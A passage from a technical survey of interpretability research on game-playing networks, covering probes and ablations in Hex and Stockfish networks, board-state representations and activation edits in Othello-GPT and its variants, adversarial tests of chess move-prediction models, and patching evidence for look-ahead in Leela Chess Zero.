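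They tested nine patterns that players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of one colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player fills the other and connects the stones. Like a fork, a bridge requires several conditions to hold at once, so changing one cell can destroy it.

For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For the boards without the pattern, they scattered the pattern's stones at random, so that both kinds of board had the same number of stones and a probe couldn't succeed by counting them.

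Their control also accounts for the possibility that a probe, rather than the network, might compute the pattern. They moved every cell to a new location, in the same way for every board, and fitted a second set of probes to the network's activations on these scrambled boards. Scrambling keeps all the information but destroys the geometry that matters in Hex. A probe that works out the pattern from the positions of the stones should do about as well on scrambled boards as on real ones. Lovering and colleagues therefore report selectivity, the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones.

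To test whether the program used the patterns, the researchers built 100 boards for each of the seven that help their owner. On every board the opponent was about to win, and the program could win only by answering the opponent's moves correctly. The other two patterns are cells not worth filling. A dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. The program passed the test for these two patterns if it left such cells empty for the rest of the game.

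By the end of training, the network encoded the helpful patterns with good selectivity in most cases, and the program used all of them to win. The network encoded dead and captured cells less well, and in about a quarter of the tests on those cells, the program placed a stone in one.

That failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program may have recognized dead cells when its training gave it no reason to avoid filling them. The training rewarded winning regardless of speed, so the program wasn't penalized for wasting a move in a won game. In one won position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

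Encoding and use differed more clearly in two other results. In ladders, where one player chases the other along an edge, probes did nearly as well on scrambled boards as on real ones, so selectivity was low. But the program handled ladders correctly in play. Lovering and colleagues think ladders are easy for any probe because they can occur in only a few places on the board. The low selectivity therefore doesn't show how well the network encodes ladders.

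Play began to improve about halfway through training, before probe accuracy did. The search passed the tests earlier than the policy head did on its own, and the policy head learns by imitating the search. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers these patterns and the network absorbs them later. They counted each improvement as beginning when the measure had risen 5% above its starting value, and a 5% rise in games won isn't necessarily comparable to a 5% rise in probe accuracy. Still, the result shows that a program can handle a tactic correctly before probes can find it in the network.

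The program could also pass the tests of use without nine separate concepts. Lovering and colleagues point out that one rule, to interrupt the opponent's chain when it is about to win, would fit all the helpful patterns. They didn't check whether the program misplays the boards where the probe fails, which would have linked encoding to use more directly.

### Probe accuracy and playing strength in Stockfish

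Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how much a network uses a concept by training new versions of it without examples of that concept. They used the small neural network with which Stockfish now evaluates positions. One version, for example, was trained without any positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops. Each version then played 9,000 games against a network trained on the full data.

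| Concept removed from training | Rating points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

They also probed the fully trained network for the same six concepts, using a million positions from online games. Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with nearly identical accuracy, although removing the bishop pair lowered the rating about twice as much as removing the knight pair. Across the six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and rating loss was 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a small neural network probe. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 0.81 with only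 six concepts.

The drop in probe accuracy after removing examples of a concept from training was a better guide, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.92. For the less important concepts, probes were about as accurate on a network that had never trained on an example of the concept, so a high score doesn't show that the network learned the concept from examples.

None of the six concepts is a tactic, and all depend only on which pieces are on the board or the colour of the squares they occupy. Pálsson and Björnsson also warn that removing positions may remove other useful knowledge along with the concept. Still, if accuracy is an unreliable guide to importance for a concept as simple as a bishop pair, there is little reason to trust it more for forks.

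In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to compress the 768 entries encoding a chess board into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the board from them. It succeeded almost perfectly, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly all the information. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen. A small neural network used as a probe did not become worse.

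So when a linear probe's accuracy falls, the network may still represent the information in another form. This could explain the drop for threats in AlphaZero's later blocks. It may also apply to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), which found that human concepts became harder to read in the deeper layers of a chess network. That study adds little about forks, because its concepts come from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of chess positions grouped by theme, and are mostly strategic.

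### From readable to represented

A more powerful probe can recover information that a linear one misses, but it can also do more of the work itself. One of the probes in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reads the activations of every token at once:

S(R) = σ(v₂ · max(0, Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

R is the table of activations, with one row for each token, and the v's and b's are the probe's adjustable numbers. Suppose an activation is 1 at a token when some fact is true there. If v₁ gives a weight of 1 to two tokens, with activations a and b, and b₁ is −1, the middle of the formula becomes max(0, a + b − 1), which is the "and" unit from the previous section. The probe itself could therefore combine two facts that are stored separately. A penalty on the weights discourages this but doesn't prevent it.

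Even a simple probe may be detecting a graded quantity. For example, an activation might count how many valuable pieces a knight attacks. A probe that tests whether the count is above 1.5 would give the right answer for every unpinned knight, but the network would have encoded a count, which the probe turns into a yes or no. McGrath and colleagues found a possible example in AlphaZero, using a method that looks for recurring patterns in the activations without any labels. One pattern in the third block seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. A count of zero on c7 would mean that the square is safe for the knight, the last condition in the fork formula. The researchers caution that such interpretations need quantitative testing before anyone can treat them as definitive.

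Whether a count of attackers is a discrete representation depends on how later layers use it. The network treats safety as an either/or condition if those layers respond only to whether the count is zero, but not if each extra attacker shifts the output a little more. Probe accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on which side of the threshold the probe's output falls on.

A probe may also detect a different concept that usually accompanies the intended one. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe's predictions differed most from Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The probe had apparently detected the possible capture, which Stockfish accounts for in its search rather than in this score. A probe for forks could similarly detect checks, since every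 fork that includes the king is also a check.

Near misses would expose this kind of substitution. Moving the queen from a8 to b8 after Nc7+ removes the fork but leaves the check, so a probe that relies on checks would still classify the position as a fork. Positions sampled from human games rarely come in such pairs. The Hex boards are better matched, but scattering a pattern's stones at random usually moves them far, so most of those boards aren't near misses either.

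McGrath and colleagues describe their results as correlation, not causation. They suggest changing the activations that a probe reads and measuring the effect on later layers, but warn that such a change could push the network into a state that no real position produces, making its output meaningless. Lovering and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. Later sections cover probes for future moves in Leela Chess Zero and for board states in Othello, where researchers went on to intervene on the network.

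## Board states inside networks trained only on move sequences

The chess and Hex networks in the previous section receive the board as input. A network that receives only a list of moves has to work out the position before it can encode anything about it. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

### Othello as a list of moves

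In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns the trapped discs over.

Suppose Black opens with d3, which traps the white disc on d4. The left-hand diagram shows the middle of the board afterwards, with stars on the squares where White can play.

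```
   After d3              With e4 turned over

   c  d  e  f            c  d  e  f
2  .  .  .  .         2  *  .  .  .
3  *  B  *  .         3  *  B  .  .
4  .  B  B  .         4  *  B  W  .
5  *  B  W  .         5  *  B  W  .
6  .  .  .  .         6  *  .  .  .
```

In the right-hand diagram, the disc on e4 is white instead of black. That one change makes e3 illegal and makes c2, c4 and c6 legal. No game can reach this position, because White always has exactly one disc after Black's first move.

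Whether a move is legal is a discrete condition made up of smaller ones. White can play e3 if e3 is empty, e4 is black and e5 is white, or if a similar pattern holds along another line. A corner square has 18 such patterns, because three lines lead away from it and each can contain one to six trapped discs.

Othello-GPT learns only from sequences of tokens. There is one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move, and the tokens carry no information about which squares are neighbours. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied an eight-layer version trained only to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that more than 99% of its predictions are legal.

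### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. According to Singh and colleagues' summary of the results, linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while small neural network probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

Nanda and colleagues then relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were more accurate than the earlier neural-network probes. The table gives the share of squares each probe classified correctly at three of the eight layers, which are numbered 0 to 7.

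| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on an untrained network | 35.1% | 34.8% | 34.4% |
| Linear: black, white or empty | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Small neural network: black, white or empty | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Without looking at the network at all, guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

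The choice of labels matters so much because converting between them is a parity problem. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m · t = 1. The neural-network probe can compute this product. A linear probe can only add m and t, so it couldn't read the colour even from perfect encodings of both. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73% over a full game, close to the 75% in the table.

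A discrete condition can look absent from a network because the experimenter has chosen the wrong categories. For example, a probe for "White has a fork" might fail on a network that encodes "the player to move has a fork". Nanda and colleagues found attention heads in Othello-GPT that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's, which is separate evidence that the network uses the categories "mine" and "yours".

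### Turning over a disc in the activations

To test whether the network uses this board to choose its moves, Nanda and colleagues repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues that changes the encoded board but not the input.

The diagrams above can serve as an example. After the single move d3, the network should predict c3, c5 and e3. The experimenter takes the direction that the probe reads as "e4 is mine" and adds it to the residual stream:

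x′ = x + α · p(e4, mine)

Here x is the residual stream, p is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit. Nanda and colleagues made this edit at every layer and let the network finish its computation. If the network uses this encoding, its predictions should switch to the five legal moves in the right-hand diagram, but if the probe has only found information the network doesn't use, the predictions should stay the same.

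They ran this test on 1,000 partial games. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it.

| Method | Average errors per board |
|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 |
| Li and colleagues' edit, which adjusts the activations step by step using a nonlinear probe | 0.12 |
| Adding one linear direction | 0.10 |

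Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means the network's list was correct for at least about 95% of the edited boards. Removing a disc from the encoded board worked about as well as turning one over. Li and colleagues also found that their edits worked on boards that no game can reach, so the network can't have been relying on positions memorized in training.

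Editing the encoded board gives much stronger evidence that the network uses it than probe accuracy alone. A single edit made some moves legal and others illegal, and the network's predictions changed to match in both cases. However, editing every layer at once doesn't show where the network uses the board.

The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction encoding this for one flipped disc, the average error measured against the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

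Singh and colleagues tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three categories. That rules out a second copy that a linear probe could read at that layer.

With 64 squares and three possible states for each, the linear probes find 192 separate directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have common parts. Their probe scores each combination of a square s and a state c as

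score(s, c) = r_sᵀ · B · f_c

where r_s is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the state, and B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations. The same "mine" vector serves all 64 squares, and the same e4 vector serves all three states. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. A standard compression of the linear probes to about the same size reached only 85%, so the saving comes from the division into squares and states.

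The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues looked up the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were true neighbours. Edits based on this probe produced almost no errors, even when they changed several discs at once, but the researchers tried many edit strengths on every test position, which makes success easier than with one fixed strength. The result shows that "e4 is mine" need not be an isolated feature, since its direction can be assembled from a part for e4 and a part for "mine", though the researchers don't claim that the network itself builds its board this way.

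### One update rule or many local ones

Othello-GPT has to reconstruct much of the board position from the whole list of moves at once. It can't store the board and update it after each move through a whole game because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do that. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays filled once someone has played there. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have already appeared in the move sequence. Right after this step, a linear probe distinguishes empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy.

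Colours are harder to track because a disc can turn over many times. In 2024, researchers who had examined individual neurons proposed that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are usually right, rather than one general procedure that works anywhere on the board. Singh and colleagues describe one such rule: if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, a particular neuron in layer 1 pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it also applies when the move at A4 trapped discs only along another line. In that case, the discs on B4 and C4 keep their old colours, and other parts of the network have to correct the result.

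Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the state of any square, the latest move, or which discs that move turned over. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Trees also predicted activations better than a regression that only adds up separate contributions from the squares. Many neurons therefore respond to combinations of squares, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own. Othello's rules define legal moves by combinations of this kind.

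The researchers then tested whether these neurons affect the network's predictions. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, either of which makes a move there legal. They set the neurons matching one pattern to zero and measured how the move's probability changed in positions with only that pattern and in positions with only the other.

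| Effect on the legal move | Pattern matching the removed neurons | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| Falls below 1%, leaving out the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The abstract gives the difference as roughly 5- to 10-fold. Only the stricter thresholds on the 48 outer squares match that figure. Over all 60 squares, the thresholds give a ratio of three or four. The effect is still selective, as expected if the neurons detect the patterns their trees describe.

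But in 71% of cases the legal move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the ablation, so something else in the network must also detect the pattern. The network also still ranked every legal move above every illegal one in 99.4% of positions. This ranking is a weak test, because illegal moves start with almost no probability, so a legal move can lose most of its own and still rank above them.

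Singh and colleagues also replaced the outputs of the well-fitted neurons with those of their trees, across whole groups of layers. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy. This is good evidence that the rules capture what those neurons contribute.

It is less clear how much of the network works this way. More than half the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a small tree. Some may follow rules that need more than four questions, since a move that traps four discs in a line depends on six squares. Others may work only in groups. Singh and colleagues also cite Jim Maar (2025), who found circuits that carry changes in disc ownership from one move to the next across the whole board and don't reduce to local rules.

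Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the fully correct board. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, the network may be able to use a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by discs of one colour. Yet edits to the encoded board still changed the predictions correctly in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

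### When the same moves give different boards

In ordinary Othello, a list of moves determines the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on two games at once, with 20 million sequences from each, so the moves alone no longer determined the board. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a player turns over only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line, so a move that traps three discs leaves the middle one unchanged instead of turning over all three as in classic Othello. The same list of moves can be legal in both games for a long time while the two boards become increasingly different.

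The network's encodings of the two games' boards overlapped almost completely. The directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical) in the early and late layers. Edits made with one game's probe changed predictions for the other game nearly as effectively as edits made with the matching probe. The directions differed most for the squares where the two games' boards were most likely to differ.

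A separate mechanism in the middle of the network handles squares where the two sets of rules give different states. One MLP produces a strong signal on these squares and almost none elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer passes the signal on. Chawla and colleagues tested this mechanism on sequences legal in both games, looking only at next moves legal in exactly one of them. Without intervention, 48% of the probability on such moves went to those legal only in the classic game. Pushing the mechanism towards NoMidFlip reduced that share to 1%, and pushing it the other way raised it to 68%. Doing the same to a comparable attention head had no effect.

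The outcome differed for a variant called DelFlank, in which players remove trapped discs and may play next to any disc of their own. Random DelFlank games soon include a move that classic rules forbid, so of 20 million training games, about 19,500 would still be legal in both games at move 5 and about 19 at move 10. On longer sequences that were legal in both, probes recovered the classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering an early layer towards DelFlank raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%.

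Dropping the DelFlank board costs almost nothing in training, because such a sequence nearly always comes from a classic game. But the DelFlank reading is still a valid one, and the network has largely lost it. How well a network tracks a board can therefore depend on how often its training requires that board. (These were small networks, and Chawla and colleagues tried only equal mixtures of two games.)

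### Chess positions outside ordinary play

Chess networks show the same dependence on training. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on ten million human games to output the full position after every move. Unlike Othello-GPT, these networks had the correct board as a training target, so the benchmark measures how well a network can learn to track a position with direct supervision. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right, covering the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, en passant and the move counters.

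The researchers compared a transformer with three kinds of recurrent network. The recurrent networks did much better at small sizes. At the largest size, with about 35 to 43 million parameters, all four architectures got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions right in new human games and 96.6% to 99.03% in random legal games of the same lengths. Although the rules are the same in both tests, the share of wrong positions was at least ten times higher in the random games.

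The networks made far more errors on random games left at their natural length, which is usually longer. The accuracy of one recurrent network, Gated DeltaNet, fell from 98.71% to 61.19%, and the best network reached around 80%. An error in a single move counter makes the whole position count as wrong, so some of these errors may not involve the pieces.

### Searching for sequences that fail

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built an opponent that chooses its moves to cause errors, unlike random games, which are unusual but not designed to do so. They call a network sound if its top-ranked move is legal after every possible legal sequence, so a single counterexample shows that it is unsound.

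They trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. In the test, the opponent plays White, making only legal moves, and the network replies as Black. In the version of the attack reported below, the opponent chooses the move after which the network would give the highest total probability to illegal replies. Each test game starts with ten moves from a training game, and the attack succeeds if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

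| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games failed against random moves | Games failed against the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 8 million by the Stockfish engine | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million by humans | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

These figures are for networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next token. None of the 24 networks was sound. If the network in the last row made errors independently at its ordinary rate, it would make an illegal move in about 7% of games in which it played 50 moves, but the search made it fail in almost half.

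Some failures provide little evidence about how a network represents the board. An earlier version of the search made the network trained on ten million random games choose an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly end the game in 50.2%. Balogh and Jelasity also trained networks on all legal continuations instead of only the one played. The network trained this way on human games failed in 95.1% of games, but many networks of this type broke down when a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data.

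The apparent robustness of the ordinary network trained on human games depended on familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network gives high probability to only a few sensible moves, which keeps its games close to those in its training data. When the games started with 20 random legal moves, the earlier search succeeded 66.7% of the time, up from just under 40%. After 60 random moves it succeeded 86.4% of the time. (A later section covers networks that receive unusual boards directly as input.)

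### Correct boards and illegal moves

Errors in the encoded board can account for some illegal moves. With a probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly, about 23% of 64-square boards would have at least one wrong square if the errors were independent. In the diagrams at the start of this section, one wrong disc changed whether four moves were legal. An opponent searching for failures needs to find only a few such boards.

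In the chess networks, however, the encoded board was often right when the move was illegal. Balogh and Jelasity built a second opponent that chose moves to make the board probe as inaccurate as possible. It confused the probe but was poor at forcing illegal moves. Against the network trained on ten million random games, it won 54.1% of the time, less often than an opponent playing random moves. When the network trained on human games made an illegal move against this opponent, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read from the activations in 81% of cases.

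Adding the board as a second training target led to the same conclusion. The model trained on human games then encoded the board so well that its probe identified almost every square correctly in new games, but the search still made the model fail in 41.7% of games.

The errors also suggest that many mistakes arise in working out the legal moves from the board. Attempts to move a piece that couldn't move, for instance because it was blocked or the player had to answer a check, were among the most common. Whether a pinned piece can move depends on the king, the piece, an attacker and every square between them. As with the fork, these conditions rarely all hold at once, so a network can get some of these cases wrong and still play legal moves more than 99% of the time.

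An ablation in *MetaOthello* shows that a rarely needed mechanism can have little effect on average performance. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the circuit that separates classic Othello from NoMidFlip, the probability the model assigned to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability it assigned to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

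Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that the boards found by probes play no causal role in most of their networks. They also found that the activation changes that would most improve the probe's answer were almost unrelated to those that would most improve the predicted move. But their probes read only the last layer. In Othello-GPT, the early and middle layers seem to build the board and later ones turn it into moves, so the network may no longer be using the board by the last layer. Their tests also compare the probe with the output, whereas the Othello experiments edit the board in the activations. The attacks show that a correct board encoding in the last layer doesn't guarantee a legal move, but they leave open whether chess networks use the board in earlier layers.

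## Patching and ablation tests of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The attacks in the previous section left open whether chess networks use what their earlier layers encode. Researchers can test this by changing a network's activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's input contains the board but not the moves that should follow the next one, so they looked for those moves inside the network.

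The tests used Leela's network without search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. A bot that plays straight from the policy head of a slightly smaller Leela network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs' ratings.

Each square is one token, so an experimenter can change the activations for h4 and leave the other 63 squares alone. The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, changing the activations on the landing square of a future move should affect the output more than changing them on most other squares.

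Leela normally receives the seven previous positions as well, but an edited board has no history. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network to give the same output with or without a history, and used that version throughout.

### Choosing the puzzles and the edits

In these studies, each turn by either player counts as one move, so the first and third moves are the player's and the second is the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6 on the first move, Black's pawn has to capture it on the second, and White plays a rook to h4 on the third, giving checkmate.

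Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They kept the puzzles that Leela solves but a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, does not. The smaller network had to assign a probability of at most 10% to each move the player needs to find and at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was hard to find but the reply was obvious. (Both follow-up studies below list these thresholds as 5% and 70%.) Leela had to assign at least 50% to each of the player's moves. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

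Jenner and colleagues then looked for a small edit to each board that makes the winning move fail. An edit could add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move any other piece to an empty square, which gives a few hundred candidates in a typical position. They kept an edit only if it lowered Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% and barely affected the smaller network's. They discarded edits that made the position much better for the player, since those often offer something else to capture. Of the remaining edits, they used the one that changed the smaller network's output least.

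Moving the queen from a8 to b8, as in the opening example, would be a poor choice here. It lets the queen capture on c7, and the filter is meant to remove edits with such an obvious effect. Another problem is that the knight lands on a8 on the third move. If the activations on a8 mattered, we couldn't tell whether they encoded the future capture or only the queen's presence.

These edits count as answer-changing because they change Leela's own output. The experiment excludes edits that should have changed Leela's move but didn't, so it can't measure how often that happens.

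### Patching one square at a time

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the original board and on the edited board. They then ran the original board again, but at one layer they replaced the activations of one square with those from the edited board, and let the network finish. They repeated this for every square and every layer. The measure was the fall in the log-odds of the winning move:

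log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that Leela gives the move.

Patching the edited square has the largest effect in the early layers, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, patching the landing square of the first move has the largest effect, because the policy head reads the move's score from it. Neither result is evidence for or against look-ahead. The landing square of the third move is more informative, because the edit didn't change it and the policy head doesn't need it to score the first move. Jenner and colleagues found that patching this square after layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle.

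A fall of 1.88 in log odds lowers a probability of 50% to 13%, but it lowers 95% only to 74%, so the move would still rank first. The average therefore shows that information on the third move's square affects the output, but it doesn't show that removing this information usually changes Leela's choice.

The results were similar when the researchers measured the value head's predicted chance of winning instead of the probability of the move. The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even when the first move landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but the reply is obvious in most of these puzzles, and hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look any worse.

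### Attention heads that connect the moves

If the network stores information about the third move on that move's landing square, some part of it has to carry that information to the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) stood out.

An attention head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every other square. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in head L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, but setting just this one to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero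 together had a much smaller effect.

The effects are also smaller in most puzzles. L12H12 may be only one of several routes, and some puzzles may not involve look-ahead.

Other heads follow the way pieces move. By inspecting examples, the researchers identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A knight head could combine the information needed to recognize a fork, since the king and the queen both stand a knight's move from the forking square. To test whether such heads compute the consequences of the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. In the puzzle with the mate on h4, these are the rook heads. They left open the connection back to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself.

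This test used puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move. The log-odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking information from a random square had little effect. This selectivity is good evidence that the network uses what a particular piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

### Reading the third move from the activations

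Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. It scores every square y using the activations on y and on the first move's landing square t₁:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are learned matrices. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. Attention weights have the same form, so the probe's calculation resembles one that L12H12 could perform.

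After layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe may compute some of the answer itself, but the control shows that it can't compute most of it from the board alone. The choice of puzzles also made the probe's task easier, since each has a single best line and Leela solves them all.

### Sacrifices and forks

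These results depend on the selection of puzzles more than the averages show. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The share was 47% before filtering. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, nearly all the effects are much weaker. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095, so the head may be doing something else.

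*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorts the puzzles by the squares their moves land on. A puzzle is type 112 if the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another, and type 123 if all three squares differ. The fork from the first section is type 123 because the knight lands on c7, the king steps to a second square, and the knight captures on a8.

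Patching the third move's square had a smaller effect in type 123 than in type 112, and no single attention head mattered much. Results were weakest in type 122, in which the third move recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. So the clearest evidence for look-ahead comes from sacrifices, and the evidence is weaker for the group that includes simple forks. Our fork would probably not have passed the filters anyway, because the king has several possible replies and a small network might well find the check.

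### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz repeated the tests on lines of five and seven moves. Patching the fifth move's square lowered the log-odds of the first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth elsewhere, but barely visible when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. The effects for the third move followed the same order. Cruz suggests that the network handles the third and fifth moves in a similar way, rather than learning a separate rule for each distance.

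The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square had a small effect, and the probe for it was only slightly more accurate than one on a random network. The count includes the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

Several heads do this. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters more in lines that don't. L12H12 can carry information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's and, in some types of puzzle, also to the third move's.

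Cruz's probes also recovered the landing squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no large direct effect when they differed from the player's landing squares. The network may not use this information, or it may use it through paths that patching a single square doesn't reveal.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle. To test whether Leela compares two lines, Cruz looked for puzzles with two competing first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and a clear continuation. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of one first move made the other more likely, which is unsurprising because the two compete directly in the policy head. But patching the third move's square in one line also often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as we would expect if the network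 compares where the two lines lead. The groups were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects varied between them.

Cruz acknowledges that these results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, the network might have learned a pattern like "a rook can mate on h4 if the h-file opens" and stored it on h4, without working through the moves one after another. In either case, the first move's probability depends on whether a particular follow-up works, which is the kind of condition this report is about. Neither study patched activations partway, though, so they don't show whether the output changes gradually or suddenly as that information disappears. (The tests also concern squares and moves, not named tactics. The next section covers units for forks, which Monroe and colleagues found in Maia-3, and ablations of single heads, such as one that suppresses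 aimless knight moves, mentioned in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).)

### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner et al. and Cruz mostly studied puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles it gets wrong, using a readout that turns the activations at any layer into move probabilities.

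The method extends the logit lens, a technique developed for language models. To read layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues let the network run normally up to that layer and then set the outputs of all later attention and MLP steps to zero. The activations still pass through the later layers' rescaling steps, without their added constants, and then through the usual policy head. Unlike a probe, the method needs no training, which matters here because a readout trained to match the final output would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

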